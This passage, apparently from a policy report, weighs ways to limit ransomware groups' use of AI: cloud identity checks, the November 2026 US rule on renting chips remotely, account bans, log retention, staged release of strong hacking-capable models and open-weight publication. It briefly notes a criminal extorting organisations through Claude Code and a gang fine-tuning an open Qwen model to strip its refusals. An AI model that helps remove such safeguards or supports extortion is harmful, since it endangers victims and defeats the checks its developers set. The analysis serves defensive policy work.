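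The cost to honest companies depends on how widely the rules apply. Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the 2024 proposal potentially burdensome in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The proposal's definition of a cloud service included services that translate web addresses or speed up the delivery of web pages, which have little to do with AI. Many of the companies affected would be small. Most members of i2Coalition, a trade group of hosting and cloud companies, are small or medium-sized, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). A rule that covered only rentals of advanced AI chips would avoid most of this cost.

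The privacy objection is harder to answer, because ransomware groups steal the kind of file that identity checks create. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that compulsory checks create stores of personal data that thieves can steal. He cites the theft of data on about 1.2 million people from a company that served recycling centres in Flanders. That company wasn't checking identities for a cloud service, but a chip-rental company with thousands of passport scans would be a better target. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also reports an objection that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with privacy rules. Limiting the checks to customers who rent whole servers of advanced chips would reduce the problem, though those customers' records would still need protection.

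Cloud companies could instead watch for suspicious patterns of use. According to the same paper, a search for software flaws probably wouldn't use enough computing to stand out. Even if it did, the pattern would look the same whether the customer wanted to fix the flaws or exploit them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building rule enforcement into the chips themselves, but acknowledges that these chips would have the same problem and that some misuse would be too small for them to catch.

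### The US chip rule of 19 November 2026

The newest American rule makes data centres look more closely at their customers, but it targets Chinese companies, not criminals. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) said the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips abroad.

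Under a US interim final rule, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 points, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s.

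| What a group would rent | Points | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, to host a model | 126,000 | 1% |
| 256 H100s, as many chips as CyberFactory used | 4 million | 34% |
| 3,200 H100s, for the smaller new model | 51 million | 421% |

Only the group training a new model would exceed the limit by itself. V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers* says the embargoed countries include Russia, so a gang's front company in Moscow would count towards a data centre's total. A front company in another country would count only if the data centre found out who owned it, though Johnson's (2026) *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* reports that the rule requires checks on indirect ownership.

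Companies have gone further than the rule requires. Chip sellers have told rental companies that they will get no GPUs if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia also wants to see rental companies' customer lists before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). One rental company, Bitdeer, has blocked connections from the embargoed countries and tightened identity checks on all its customers, according to *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026). If others do the same, criminals may find fewer companies willing to rent to them, even though the rule isn't aimed at them.

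The rule may affect ransomware groups most by slowing the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. If limits on computing power delayed a new model by six months, groups would have to keep using an older one that, at AISI's estimated rate of progress, could handle tasks only about 40% as long.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer to the subject of criminal AI. It would give BIS clear authority over foreign customers who use American chips through the internet, and the Senate version mentions training AI models that can carry out offensive cyber operations. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and by March it was waiting in a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS would still have to write the rules, and it could well set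 a limit as high as the one in the November rule.

### Closing criminals' accounts

Renting access to AI models is the cheapest option and the one most ransomware groups use, so enforcement by AI companies probably affects more attacks today than any chip rule. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) that it had banned a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The ban cut off the criminal's access through those accounts, but only after these attacks.

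Closing a criminal's account would cost them little if they could easily open another. If a company closed one every working day, replacements at $18, the lowest price of a Z.ai subscription, would cost about $4,500 a year, or 5% of the ordinary affiliate's surplus. The interruptions would probably hurt the criminal more than the cost, especially during an attack. Companies could make accounts harder to replace by verifying customers' identities before opening them.

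Middlemen weaken AI companies' checks on customers. Aur0ra used Claude through Cursor, and affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen used commercial models through OpenRouter. The AI company may then know only the middleman, so the middleman has to identify the criminal or pass on enough information for the AI company to do so.

Investigators also need records. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 days for some advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Gambit's ten Aur0ra cases spanned seven weeks, so an AI company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the logs from the earliest attacks before the last one happened.

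Storing conversations for longer would help the police, but it would also mean keeping more of everyone else's. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to want nothing kept, and OpenAI lets approved customers opt out. A company could keep records for longer only when its software flags a likely attack. It would still keep some innocent security testers' records, because their requests can look the same as a criminal's.

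Closing accounts doesn't affect a group that hosts its own model, so much better enforcement would give more groups a reason to host one.

### Holding back the strongest models

An AI company can also decide who gets a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let them use the model to secure their own software. In June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

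The restriction kept criminals from renting a model of that class for about two months, and the safeguards on Fable 5 may have held them back for longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Other developers caught up fairly quickly, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

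A head start helps defenders only if they can use it to fix flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a fix rate of about 4%. Some fixes may be missing from the list, but the maintainers, who are often volunteers, seem to have been unable to keep up. Paying more people to write and check fixes would probably have achieved more than a few extra weeks of restricted access.

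The main objection to a limited release is that it leaves out small defenders. A hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to be among the selected organisations. Supporters can answer that the hospital still benefits when the maker of its software fixes a flaw, provided the hospital installs the update. Many ransomware victims don't install updates, and in some cases attackers get in with a reused password, which no software fix would prevent.

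### Whether to publish open weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A staged release loses most of its value when somebody publishes an equally good model. Developers train open models to refuse criminal requests, but others can change that behaviour, as the makers of The Gentlemen's altered Qwen model did. Criminal groups depend on somebody publishing a good model before they can host or specialise their own.

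Defenders use open-weight models too. An organisation that hosts one can test its own network without telling an AI company where the weaknesses are. Researchers also need the weights. Avery, Li and colleagues all started from open-weight models, which they could train for security work, and so did *RedShell*. Closed models can refuse that work, and a student or a small company may find it difficult to register for the strongest ones.

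The United States doesn't currently control the export of model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control in January 2025, but only for certain advanced closed models, and the November 2026 rule removed it. A new American control on open weights would miss the most important models for this purpose, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Chinese companies published them.

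If all developers nevertheless stopped publishing weights today, closed models would keep improving, and a year from now open models would be about 17 months behind them instead of about five. At AISI's rate, the best open model would then handle tasks about a twelfth as long as the best closed model could, down from about half as long. This would do little to protect poorly defended victims, because criminal groups would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro.

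Ransomware alone is a fairly weak reason to stop the publication of open-weight models at present. Most known groups rent their AI, so they would lose little, while security researchers would lose tools they rely on. Ransomware would become a stronger reason if AI companies got good at keeping criminals out, because open-weight models would then be the obvious alternative for banned groups.

Developers could also delay publishing a model instead of withholding it entirely, and let defenders use it in the meantime. A six-month delay would give software makers time to find and fix some of the flaws the model could exploit. The delay would work only if every leading developer of open-weight models took part, since a ransomware group needs just one of them to publish early.
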